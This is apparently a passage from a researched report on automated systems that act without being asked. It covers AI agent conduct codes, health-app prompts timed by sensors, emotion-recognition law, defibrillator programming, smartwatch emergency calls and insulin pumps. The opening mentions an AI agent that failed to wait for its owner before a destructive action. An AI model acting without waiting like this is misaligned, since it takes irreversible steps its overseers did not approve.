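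Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones. For example, if someone asks Claude to fix a bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions by itself that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, so an agent must infer some of its limits. In the invoice case, evidence that the writer would object is a reason to hold back, but the agent can't take signs that the writer wouldn't mind as permission.

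The constitution says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It asks for special caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *THE Journal*'s *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the draft appeared in September, and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

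All three companies put human oversight above finishing the task, and under any of their documents Yue's agent should have waited. They differ more on cases that no instruction covers. OpenAI explicitly wants its more capable models to use judgment in those cases, and Anthropic relies on judgment too. Microsoft's ranking settles conflicts between human control and finishing a task, but a forgotten invoice involves no such conflict until the agent tries to send it. Whether the agent should mention the invoice, and how sure it should be first, depends on its estimate of what its owner would want.

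An agent that loses an instruction to wait during compaction can't obey it, however faithful the agent is to human intent. But if the model had learned in training a general rule to pause before destroying anything, it could still have stopped before the first deletion.

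## Phone prompts timed by stress and activity

Background agents such as dots infer needs from their owner's messages. Some health apps instead use a person's movement or heart rate to decide whether to suggest a walk or a breathing exercise. Researchers call this a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*. The app only makes suggestions, so its value depends mainly on whether and when it makes them.

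*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these prompts with help that stays in an app until the user opens it. Such help works only if people realize they need it and remember it's there. A prompt requires neither, but it interrupts people, and those who get too many may stop noticing them (*habituation*) or stop using the app.

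The table shows the five parts of such an intervention in two experiments. HeartSteps encouraged inactive adults to walk, and Sense2Stop prompted people who were quitting smoking to manage their stress.

| Part | HeartSteps | Sense2Stop |
|---|---|---|
| *Decision point*, when the app may send a prompt | Five times a day, set by each person | Every minute |
| *Measured state*, which the app uses to decide | Whether the person is driving or already walking | Whether heart and breathing signals suggest stress |
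| *Decision rule*, which links the state to an action | If neither, send a suggestion with a probability of 0.6 | Prompt at random, about equally often in stressed and unstressed periods |
| *Prompt* | Take a short walk, or get up and move | Open a stress-management app |
| *Short-term outcome* | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Stress in the next two hours |

Both decision rules include a random element because the researchers wanted to find out which prompts work. A finished app would use their findings to decide when to send prompts.

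### Randomizing every decision

An ordinary trial gives an app to half of the participants and compares the two groups at the end. This can show whether the app works, but not whether a prompt at lunchtime helped. A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes whether each person gets a prompt at each decision point, often hundreds of times per person.

The trial estimates the difference a prompt makes to the next outcome. Qian and colleagues define this effect at decision point t as:

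β(t) = E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1]

Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome after decision point t, such as the number of steps in the next half hour. The 1 stands for sending a prompt at t and the 0 for not sending one. Āₜ₋₁ is the person's record of earlier prompts, which followed the trial's random schedule. Iₜ = 1 means the person is available, and E is the average over available people.

Researchers can't observe how the same person would act at the same moment both with and without a prompt. But since chance decides who gets a prompt, the moments with and without one should be alike on average in every other way, including ways that no sensor records. If available people take an average of 288 steps after a suggestion and 253 without one, the effect is 35 steps. To get one figure for a whole trial, researchers average the effect at each decision point, β(t), giving more weight to points when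 more people were available.

*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) explains that the effect applies only to available people because prompting unavailable people would be unethical or impractical. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion to someone who seemed to be driving, was already walking or had just finished, or had muted the app, so the trial can't show what a suggestion would do at those times.

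The effect also depends on how many prompts people have been getting. Qian and colleagues compare one prompt every other day with four a day. The same message might work well on the first schedule and do almost nothing on the second, because people have stopped paying attention. A company that found a benefit from three prompts a day couldn't assume that ten would help more.

### HeartSteps and its fading effect

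HeartSteps lasted 42 days, and 37 people completed it. With five decision points a day, it could randomize a suggestion up to 7,770 times, according to Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018) in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*.

The team first planned a decision point for every waking minute. But in earlier data, employed people's step counts varied most around commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, so these seemed the best times to encourage walking. Each participant chose the exact times.

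At each decision point, an available person had a 30% chance of getting a suggestion to walk for two to five minutes, a 30% chance of a suggestion to break up sitting with a minute or two of movement, and a 40% chance of no suggestion. The researchers thought two suggestions a day was about right, but people in pilot tests missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket. The team therefore raised the planned average to three.

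A suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, or roughly 35 steps. The 95% confidence interval, about −1% to 31%, narrowly includes zero. This average includes suggestions that nobody saw. If a third went unseen and had no effect, the others added about 50 steps each, which is still only half a minute of walking.

The average also conceals a steep decline. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to the effect on the logarithm of the step count:

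effect = 0.507 − 0.018 × days since the start

This gives an increase of e^0.507 − 1, or 66%, on the first day and e^0.147 − 1, or 16%, after 20 days. The line reaches zero after about 28 days, and Seewald and colleagues likewise report that they could no longer detect an effect of walking suggestions by day 29. Extended to the last day, the line implies that a suggestion reduced walking by about a fifth, but that may just come from fitting a straight line to an effect that leveled off near zero.

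Habituation is a likely cause of the decline. But HeartSteps recorded only whether people rated a suggestion, not whether they read it, so the trial can't show whether people stopped noticing the suggestions or read them but didn't act on them.

Walking suggestions increased steps by about 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps. The second type may still have been useful, because standing up and stretching adds few steps.

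Even a clear increase in steps over half an hour might not improve anyone's health. Qian and colleagues point out that a person who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day. The project aimed at long-term activity, and testing for that would need a different trial.

HeartSteps had an easier task than most proactive systems. By joining, participants had already said they wanted to be more active and agreed to receive suggestions. The app had to time those suggestions well, and if the timing was bad, people could ignore the suggestion or mute the app for several hours.

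### From a heartbeat to a stress estimate

*Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a trial with 75 adult smokers, in which researchers also had to work out when people might need help. Many smokers blame stress for their relapses, and most relapses happen in the first week after quitting, so a prompt at a stressful moment might keep someone from smoking. Participants wore sensors for 14 days and tried to quit on the fourth day.

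The software worked in four steps:

1. A chest band recorded the heart's electrical activity and the person's breathing.
2. Every minute, a program called cStress converted these signals into a likelihood of stress between 0 and 1. Like LookOut's email classifier, it was a support vector machine.
3. Single minutes gave noisy results, so the software joined them into episodes. It discarded an episode if more than half of its minutes had poor sensor data or physical activity.
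4. In the middle of an episode, the phone classified the person as probably stressed or probably not, and then randomized whether to send a prompt.

A prompt might read "Time to surf your mood". Pressing "OK" opened one of three apps, which offered exercises in accepting emotions, rethinking negative thoughts, or meditation. Pressing "Cancel" dismissed the message. The phone didn't send a prompt if the person was driving, had received a survey in the last ten minutes, or had received a prompt in the last hour. People who hadn't smoked since quitting were supposed to get about three prompts a day, half of them during stress.

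cStress was trained to detect stress in a laboratory, where researchers put people under pressure at known times by asking them to give a speech, do mental arithmetic or put up with painful cold. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, were 0.81 and 0.90 on laboratory data. In three studies of daily life, its median scores against people's own reports of stress were 0.71, 0.72 and 0.65.

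If cStress's precision and recall are both 0.71, it misses 29% of the stress that people report, and 29% of its alarms are wrong. As on ProAgentBench, a program that always raised an alarm would have an F1 score of 0.67, almost as high as cStress's 0.71, if people reported stress half the time. If they reported it a fifth of the time, that program would score only 0.33, and 0.71 would be a strong result.

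Self-reports are also imperfect. Someone may be too busy to answer a survey at the most stressful moment, or may describe a whole afternoon as stressful because of one phone call. Some of the mismatch between cStress's results and users' reports may therefore come from errors in the reports.

### What Sense2Stop found

The last participant's final visit was in August 2019, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah. The researchers don't appear to have published a result for their main question, which was whether a prompt reduces stress over the next two hours and whether it helps more when the person is already stressed. The trial therefore provides a detailed design for acting on a body signal, but no evidence that doing so helps smokers.

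The trial did show that the data is hard to collect. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* analyzed the three days before participants quit smoking, and only 45 of the 75 had enough sensor data to include. An app that relies on a chest band can't help someone when the band has slipped or isn't being worn.

A positive result could also be hard to interpret because the trial used cStress both to decide who was stressed and to measure whether the prompt had worked. One of the apps included guided breathing, and breathing is one of the signals cStress uses, so a prompt could lower the stress estimate by slowing someone's breathing even if they felt no calmer. The secondary outcome, smoking, is less prone to this problem because the researchers counted a cigarette only if the participant reported it, whether or not sensors also detected it from wrist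 and chest movements.

### Moments when a prompt can help

*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026) describes apps that may try to infer both whether someone is at risk and whether they are *receptive*, meaning open to help. Someone can be at risk without being receptive. Battalio and colleagues expected stress to increase the risk of smoking but also to take up the attention needed to use the help. For example, a smoker in the middle of an argument might especially need a breathing exercise but be too distracted to do it.

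Sense2Stop sent prompts in calm periods as well as stressful ones. If people learn the exercises better when calm, the best time for a prompt may be before stress starts. The planning paper *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) assumed that prompts would have no effect at first, work best on the fifth day, after people had practiced, and then lose their effect as people got used to them.

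Another option is to change what the app asks for. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) describes MARS, a smoking study that randomly assigned people every two hours to an easy exercise, a more demanding one or no prompt. This design can show whether a stressed person who ignores the demanding exercise would still do the easy one.

Designers can also avoid guessing when people are receptive. BariFit, a program for weight-loss surgery patients, sent its activity suggestions as text messages, which stayed on the phone until people had time for them. Its researchers thought people would tolerate about one and a half messages a day. In *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* (2026), researchers sending activity prompts to parents of young children asked them beforehand when they would be unavailable. This is more reliable than inferring it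 from a phone's movements, but it can't account for unexpected changes, such as a child falling asleep early.

An app can also ask people about the need. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, studied 25 people waiting for psychotherapy. The app encouraged them to contact friends or family when their survey answers met the study's criteria. Over 18 days, participants completed 2,689 surveys and received 377 prompts, or about six surveys and less than one prompt per person per day. A wearable sensor could replace most of those surveys if its estimates were good enough.

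Some newer trials have run longer, which matters because the effect of HeartSteps faded within a month. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026) followed people with high blood pressure for six months, and HeartSteps II lasted a year. But long trials lose more data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) modeled HeartSteps II in detail using just ten participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing.

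The case for well-timed prompts is plausible but still not well proven. In *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), who built a stress-management app that uses such prompts, describe the evidence for these interventions in mental health as limited.

### Does a body signal reveal a need?

A person's heart may race because they are dreading a meeting, running for a bus or watching a penalty shoot-out. A motion sensor will usually identify the running. Sense2Stop used one to put physical activity in a separate category, because exercise produces many of the same signals as stress. But the person dreading the meeting and the one watching football may both be sitting still, and their heart rate and breathing may not show which of them is unhappy.

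Even when the stress estimate is correct, the person may not want a prompt. Suppose 70% of an app's stress alarms are correct, and people would welcome a prompt in half of their stressed moments. Then 35 of every 100 prompts reach someone who is stressed and wants help. A better sensor could raise this to 50 at most.

More specific states, such as craving, are even harder to detect. *RETRACE* (2026), which estimates opioid craving from wearable sensors, notes that cravings are often brief, that people may report them late or not at all, and that other causes can produce the same body signals. Withholding opioids to induce craving would raise ethical problems, so the researchers gave participants stressful tasks, such as having to sing a song after 30 seconds of preparation, and asked about craving separately. Results from these sessions may not apply to cravings in daily life, such as when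 someone passes their old dealer on the street.

A low stress reading can also mislead. Battalio and colleagues note that people have fewer episodes of physiological stress after a smoking lapse. An app that treated a drop in stress as success might stop helping someone who had just smoked.

A micro-randomized trial can avoid part of this problem. If prompts sent at high stress readings prevent more smoking than prompts sent at low ones, the reading is a useful trigger, even if some people with high readings are excited and not stressed. A false alarm then means they get an unneeded notification, which is less harmful than the app telling their employer that they were stressed.

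### The EU's ban at work and in schools

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as face, voice or heartbeat. Lawmakers argued mainly that the science behind emotion recognition is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employees and students are in a poor position to refuse.

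Under the Act, physical states such as pain and fatigue aren't emotions, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect drowsy drivers. The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Its February 2025 guidelines don't allow employers to justify general stress monitoring on health or safety grounds.

HeartSteps would be unaffected because it doesn't infer emotions. A smoker could also use an app like Sense2Stop privately. But an employer who handed out stress-sensing wristbands and received the results would probably break the law even if every employee agreed, because consent isn't one of the exceptions. A clinic's treatment program might qualify under the medical exception.

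The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission announced that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on August 2, 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, but didn't postpone the ban. The Act generally classifies emotion recognition outside work and school as high-risk, so makers of those systems have longer to comply.

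## Heart devices that act when there is no time to ask

An *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD) is a small generator under the skin of the chest that monitors the heart. When it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it delivers an electric shock without waiting for the patient's approval, because the patient may pass out within seconds and be unable to respond. Doctors therefore have to set the threshold for action in advance. For years they set ICDs to act quickly, until a 2012 trial found fewer deaths among patients whose devices were set to act less readily.

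### From a fast heartbeat to a shock

The heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. In *ventricular tachycardia* they beat too fast, often because an electrical impulse keeps circling through scar tissue. In *ventricular fibrillation* they quiver chaotically and pump almost no blood.

An ICD infers these states mainly from two quantities, the heart rate and how long it stays high, as *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains. A typical sequence has four steps:

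1. The heart rate enters a zone that the doctor has programmed, such as 200 beats a minute or more.
2. The ICD waits to see whether the fast rhythm lasts for a set time. Many models also check the timing or shape of the heart's signals, to recognize fast rhythms that start outside the ventricles.
3. If the rhythm continues, the ICD usually tries *antitachycardia pacing*, a burst of small impulses slightly faster than the heartbeat. This can interrupt the circling impulse, and patients feel little or nothing.
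4. If pacing fails, the ICD charges for several seconds and delivers a shock. Pacing rarely stops fibrillation, so in that case the ICD shocks as soon as it can.

The ICD then checks the rhythm again and can repeat the treatment, which makes it a closed loop. The patient cannot veto a shock once the sequence has started.

### Shocks that patients don't need

An *inappropriate* shock is one that the ICD gives when there is no dangerous ventricular rhythm. The heart may be racing because of exercise or a disturbance in its upper chambers, or a damaged wire may produce electrical noise that resembles heartbeats. According to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, these shocks are painful, can make patients anxious, and can themselves trigger a dangerous rhythm. Modern settings have made them less common, and about 7% of patients now receive one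 within four years.

Inappropriate shocks may also shorten lives. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, in which patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. But a failing heart is more likely to produce the rhythms that trigger such shocks, so the shocks may have been partly a sign of worse disease.

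Some treatment is unnecessary even though the ICD has identified the rhythm correctly. A ventricular tachycardia may stop by itself within seconds, while the patient is awake and feels almost nothing. If the ICD treats it anyway, doctors classify the treatment as "appropriate" because the rhythm was identified correctly.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012) tested whether ICDs should wait for faster or longer-lasting rhythms before acting. The trial, MADIT-RIT, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All had heart disease that put them at risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm, but none had experienced one yet.

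| Programming | Patients | When the ICD began treatment | Hazard ratio for a first inappropriate treatment (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 1 (comparison group) | 1 (comparison group) |
| High-rate | 500 | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) |
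| Delayed | 486 | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Patients with high-rate programming had a first inappropriate treatment, either pacing or a shock, at about a fifth of the rate of patients with conventional programming, and died at less than half the rate.

The evidence on inappropriate treatment is strong, since even the smallest reductions within the intervals are at least 60%. The evidence on death is weaker. There were 34 deaths with conventional programming, 16 with high-rate programming and 21 with delayed programming. The interval for high-rate programming runs from a 15% to a 76% reduction in the death rate, and the one for delayed programming narrowly includes no effect.

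### Why acting later could help

Both new settings avoided treating many rhythms that would have stopped by themselves. High-rate programming treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats a minute. Delayed programming still treated slower rhythms, but only if they lasted. Waiting gives an ICD more evidence about the same rhythm, which can reduce false alarms without missing a rhythm that persists, but it also delays treatment.

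Waiting seems to do little harm. In *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, Shah and Sunshine (2025) cite a 7–10% fall in the chance of survival for each minute without resuscitation. At that rate, the delayed group's extra 11-second wait at 200–249 beats a minute would reduce survival by 1–2% for a patient whose heart had stopped pumping. Many patients with tachycardia still have some circulation, so their chance of survival would fall by less.

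In an editorial on the trial, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He accepted that ICDs would then miss some important rhythms, but still expected patients to live longer.

### What the trial can't explain

Because patients were randomly assigned, the programming probably caused the drop in inappropriate treatment, but random assignment doesn't show how the programming could have prevented deaths. Most of the inappropriate treatments in the conventional group were pacing, so the obvious explanation, fewer shocks, may be incomplete. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) therefore suggests that pacing may also do harm, and questions whether every patient needs it. For example, pacing can speed up a rhythm that was about to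 end and turn it into one that needs a shock.

The lower mortality may also have been due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to measure inappropriate treatment, and only 71 patients died, so a few more or fewer deaths in one group would have changed the result noticeably. The American College of Cardiology called the findings hypothesis-generating. In a follow-up analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues wrote that the cause of the lower mortality was still "incompletely evaluated".

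The results also may not apply to people who have already survived a dangerous ventricular rhythm. They are more likely to have another, so a missed episode is a bigger risk for them.

### Later evidence and current settings

The ADVANCE III trial (2013) tested a longer wait in 1,902 patients, including some who had already had a dangerous rhythm. One group's ICDs began treatment when 18 of the last 24 beats were fast, and the other group's when 30 of the last 40 were. At 200 beats a minute, those waits last at least 5.4 and 9 seconds. The longer wait reduced the total number of treatments by 37%. It also reduced inappropriate shocks without making patients faint more often, but deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. Together, the two trials are good evidence that waiting is safe and spares patients treatment, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

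*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients in which doctors programmed ICDs even more cautiously, to act only above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of patients a year received inappropriate treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show that 220 is better than 200.

A 2015 consensus statement by four heart-rhythm societies recommends that ICDs in patients without a previous dangerous rhythm treat only rhythms above a limit of 185 to 200 beats a minute. The ICD should wait until the rhythm has lasted at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese registry study, describes a similar change after MADIT-RIT. The new advice was to wait 60 seconds before treating rhythms from 170 beats a minute,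 or only to record them.

*Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that many people had their ICDs implanted before this evidence appeared, when doctors believed that fast detection was necessary to prevent sudden death. These patients won't get the better settings unless someone finds them and reprograms their devices.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a phone app that would ask patients to confirm they were conscious when their ICD detected a fast rhythm. If they did, the ICD could hold off on treatment. The app is still only a concept, and it would help most with slower tachycardias, since a patient in fibrillation has little time to respond.

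### A watch that calls an ambulance

Google's Pixel Watch 3 and 4 can detect when a wearer loses their pulse and call emergency services. The watch can't treat the heart, so this feature is useful only if help arrives in time. Google built it for people who collapse with nobody nearby. Shah and Sunshine, who worked on it, report that in the Seattle area 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses, compared with 4% when nobody does.

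The watch shines light into the wrist and measures how much the blood and tissue reflect back, which varies with each heartbeat. It also has a motion sensor. Before it disturbs the wearer, the signals have to pass three tests in a row:

1. The pulse signal drops suddenly and the arm is still.
2. A neural network estimates a high enough probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. Stronger light and additional sensors find no weak pulse that the first measurement missed.

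The watch then vibrates and asks if the wearer is all right. The wearer can dismiss the question with a tap or a deliberate arm movement. If the wearer doesn't respond within about 15 seconds, the watch starts a loud 20-second countdown, which only a tap can cancel, according to Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025). If the countdown runs out, the watch calls the emergency number and plays a message with the wearer's location.

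Cardiac arrests are too rare and dangerous to wait for in a study, so patients with ICDs wore the watch during a scheduled test in which doctors briefly stopped their hearts and let the ICD restart them. The pulse signal looked much like that of a healthy person wearing a tight inflatable cuff on one arm, so the researchers could use cuffs to collect most of their examples.

In tests, the watch detected 69.3% of simulated losses of pulse, according to a summary published by the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025). This fell to 64.5% after an adjustment for its performance when people also simulated a collapse. Real arrests may be harder to detect. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first detailed account of a watch detecting a spontaneous arrest, in a patient at the end of life, in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a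 commercially available smartwatch*.

### Calls per million wearers

The rate of unneeded calls looks tiny for one wearer but not for a country:

| Evidence | Rate | Calls per million wearers per year |
|---|---|---|
| One study before launch | 1 false call in 7.75 years of wear | About 129,000 |
| Two studies of everyday wear before launch | 1 false call in about 21 years of wear | About 48,000 |
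| Actual use | 1 call, true or false, in 75 years of wear | About 13,000 |

Each of the first two figures depends on a single call, so both are very imprecise. For one call in 21 years of wear, the 95% interval runs from about 1,200 to 265,000 calls per million wearers. The figure from actual use is more informative. It also fits Jake Sunshine's account in UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) that false alarms were rarer after launch than in the earlier research and that emergency services haven't complained of too many calls.

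Suppose 500 in every million wearers lose their pulse while alone each year, a number chosen only for illustration. If the watch detects 64.5% of these events, it makes about 320 correct calls out of 13,000, or about 2%. If each correct call raised the chance of survival from 4% to 20%, the watch would save about 50 lives, or one for every 260 calls.

The real benefit is probably smaller. Unlike a watch, a witness can start chest compressions immediately. People who collapse in front of others may also be healthier than those who collapse alone. But even if the true benefit were a quarter as large, many people would think saving one life for every 1,000 or so calls was worthwhile.

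According to the FDA summary, wearers clear more than 98% of check-ins, which prevents a call. At one call per 75 years of wear, that implies a typical wearer gets a check-in at least every 18 months or so. Sleeping on an arm can trigger one, as can taking off the watch if it doesn't detect that it has left the wrist.

The feature is off by default, and wearers give advance permission for the call by turning it on. Google doesn't intend it for people under 22 or for those whom doctors have identified as being at high risk of sudden cardiac death, which leaves out many of the people most likely to need it.

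### Skiers and the people who answer 911

Apple added crash detection to its phones and watches in 2022. The software uses motion, location, air pressure and sound to recognize a severe car crash. It then sounds an alarm, and it calls emergency services if the owner doesn't cancel within 20 seconds. Skiers began to set it off when they fell or stopped suddenly.

Over one December weekend, the 911 center in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash calls from ski areas, and none involved an emergency, The Colorado Sun reported. Eastman reports in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* that the county's monthly total rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January. In Japan, emergency services near two ski areas in Nagano and Gifu received 134 and 135 false calls that winter, Digital Trends reported.

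A countdown works only if people who are well notice it. If 2% of well people miss a watch's check-in and unconscious people never respond, silence multiplies the odds of an emergency by 50. But a skier's phone is often deep in a padded pocket. If half of uninjured skiers miss the alarm, silence only doubles the odds, yet Apple's software treated silence the same way in both cases.

These mistakes mostly burdened other people, whereas in LookOut's formula the same person benefits from a right guess and suffers from a wrong one. A skier whose phone calls 911 by mistake may not find out, but a dispatcher has to call back and may have to send ski patrol to search. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports that a Minnesota county with one dispatcher on duty spent nearly 30 hours on 155 false calls, or almost 12 minutes each. During those calls, someone else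 having a heart attack might have to wait. A designer who counts only the owner's interests will therefore set the threshold too low.

False calls can also cause alarm fatigue. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County center, told Eastman that the volume of calls was desensitizing her team. Dispatchers in Grand County, Colorado, often screened the calls and didn't phone back unless something else suggested trouble. This in effect raised Apple's threshold, and they could have missed an unconscious skier.

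Blue Mountain Eagle's *Oops. Mt. Bachelor skiers make faulty 911 calls* reports that two of at least 30 automatic calls from an Oregon ski area involved injured people. At 12 minutes a call, that is about three hours of work for each injured person, and some of them would have reached help anyway. The technology is more useful on roads, where people can be trapped out of sight. In June 2026, firefighters in Eugene, Oregon, rescued a driver from a steep embankment after the driver's watch called 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). But Seglsten (2026), in *De aller fleste Ecall-alarmer er falske*, reports that 92% of the alarms from eCall, an emergency-call system built into cars, were false.

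Apple sent a team to Colorado and changed the software. By early 2023, a detected crash led to a ten-second delay and then a ten-second countdown with loud whoops. Dave Rossi, a Summit County official, wanted the phone to cancel the call if its owner kept moving, much as an arm movement dismisses the Pixel Watch's first question. Cancelling on movement is safer when the device is detecting a lost pulse than when it is detecting a crash, because a person without a pulse can't move deliberately for long, whereas someone with a serious crash injury may still be crawling. An Idaho sheriff's deputy quoted by Newser praises the technology but says a skier who hits a branch can still trigger a crash alert. The deputy was commenting on the rescue of a hiker who saw his watch counting down after a fall and tapped it to place the call sooner.

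### Consent before the implant, and the right to turn shocks off

Someone who agrees to an ICD gives advance permission for shocks that may come years later. Since 2018, Medicare in the United States has required doctors to discuss the choice, using a decision aid, with patients who haven't yet had a dangerous rhythm before implanting a first ICD. A useful discussion covers the risk of inappropriate shocks as well as the chance of rescue. It could also cover settings such as how long the device waits before shocking. A patient who dreads a painful shock might reasonably choose a longer delay than one who works on ladders and is more afraid of fainting.

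A patient's wishes can also change after they give permission for an ICD to act. Someone with advanced cancer may no longer want to be rescued from a sudden death that would be quicker and less painful than dying of the cancer. The ICD can't detect this change, so it may identify fibrillation correctly and still give a shock the patient doesn't want.

A clinician can turn off the shocks in minutes with an external programming device, without surgery, and leave any pacemaker function on. In an emergency, a magnet held over the chest suspends shocks on most models. Turning off the shocks doesn't stop the heart, but the device will no longer shock it out of a dangerous rhythm if one occurs. In a Heart Rhythm Society statement, Lampert, Hayes and colleagues (2010) wrote that patients who can make their own decisions have the right to request this, whether or not they are dying, and that turning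 off the shocks is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia. Clinicians who object may decline to do it themselves but should find a colleague who will. If the patient can no longer decide, a legal representative can make the request based on what the patient would have wanted.

Many patients never get to choose whether their ICD is deactivated. For *Management of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators in End-of-Life Care* (2004), Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with an ICD. Only 27 recalled a clinician discussing deactivation, usually in the last days of life. Eight said the patient had received a shock in the minutes before death. Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014) examined ICDs removed from 125 people after death and found that 31% had delivered shocks in the last 24 hours of life. Many of these people had a do-not-resuscitate order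 but an ICD still set to shock them.

A Pixel Watch owner can turn off pulse detection with a slider in an app, but a patient with an ICD has to know that turning it off is an option and needs a clinician with the right equipment to do it. Doctors could discuss this option before the implant, and again when they replace the battery or the patient's health declines.

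## Insulin pumps that dose themselves

Unlike an implanted defibrillator, which can go years without acting, an automated insulin pump adjusts its dose every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day. Its user notices few of the changes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar), so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. Too much causes *hypoglycemia*, or low glucose, which can make a person confused or unconscious.

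A pump sends insulin through an *infusion set*, a thin tube that ends under the skin. The pump delivers a steady trickle of *basal* insulin and a larger dose, called a *bolus*, for a meal or a high glucose reading.

The first automatic features only stopped insulin. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes pumps that sound an alarm at a low reading and then suspend basal insulin for up to two hours if the user doesn't respond. Later designs acted on forecasts. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes an experiment in which five programs each predicted glucose 35 minutes ahead, and the pump stopped insulin if two or three of them predicted a low. Requiring three predictions instead of two raises the threshold for acting, so the pump makes fewer needless pauses but misses more lows.

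### One cycle of Control-IQ

Control-IQ is pump software from the company Tandem Diabetes Care. It can add insulin as well as withhold it. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, set out its rules:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose.
2. The software uses the readings and the insulin already delivered to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead.
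3. It compares the forecast with four fixed levels and chooses a dose.
4. It applies limits to that dose, and the pump delivers it.
5. The next reading starts the cycle again.

| Forecast (milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood, mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces basal insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Delivers the basal rate in the user's settings |
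| 160 to 180 | Increases basal insulin |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction bolus |

For a correction, the software calculates the dose that would bring glucose down to 110, then delivers only 60% of it. It gives at most one automatic correction an hour. Sleep and exercise settings change the levels (Tandem Diabetes Care leaflet, 2021). According to the company's quick-reference guide, the pump won't give an automatic correction within 60 minutes of any bolus, even one that the user cancelled.

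These rules let the pump cut insulin much more freely than it can add it. An unneeded cut makes glucose drift up, and the pump can reverse the cut five minutes later, but nobody can take back insulin already under the skin. LookOut's formula leads to the same policy. If preventing a low does nine times as much good as a needless cut does harm, the pump should cut insulin whenever the chance of a low is above 10%. Control-IQ doesn't calculate that probability, but it gets a similar safety margin by starting to cut at a forecast of 112.5, well above the level that counts as low.

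### Falling glucose at night

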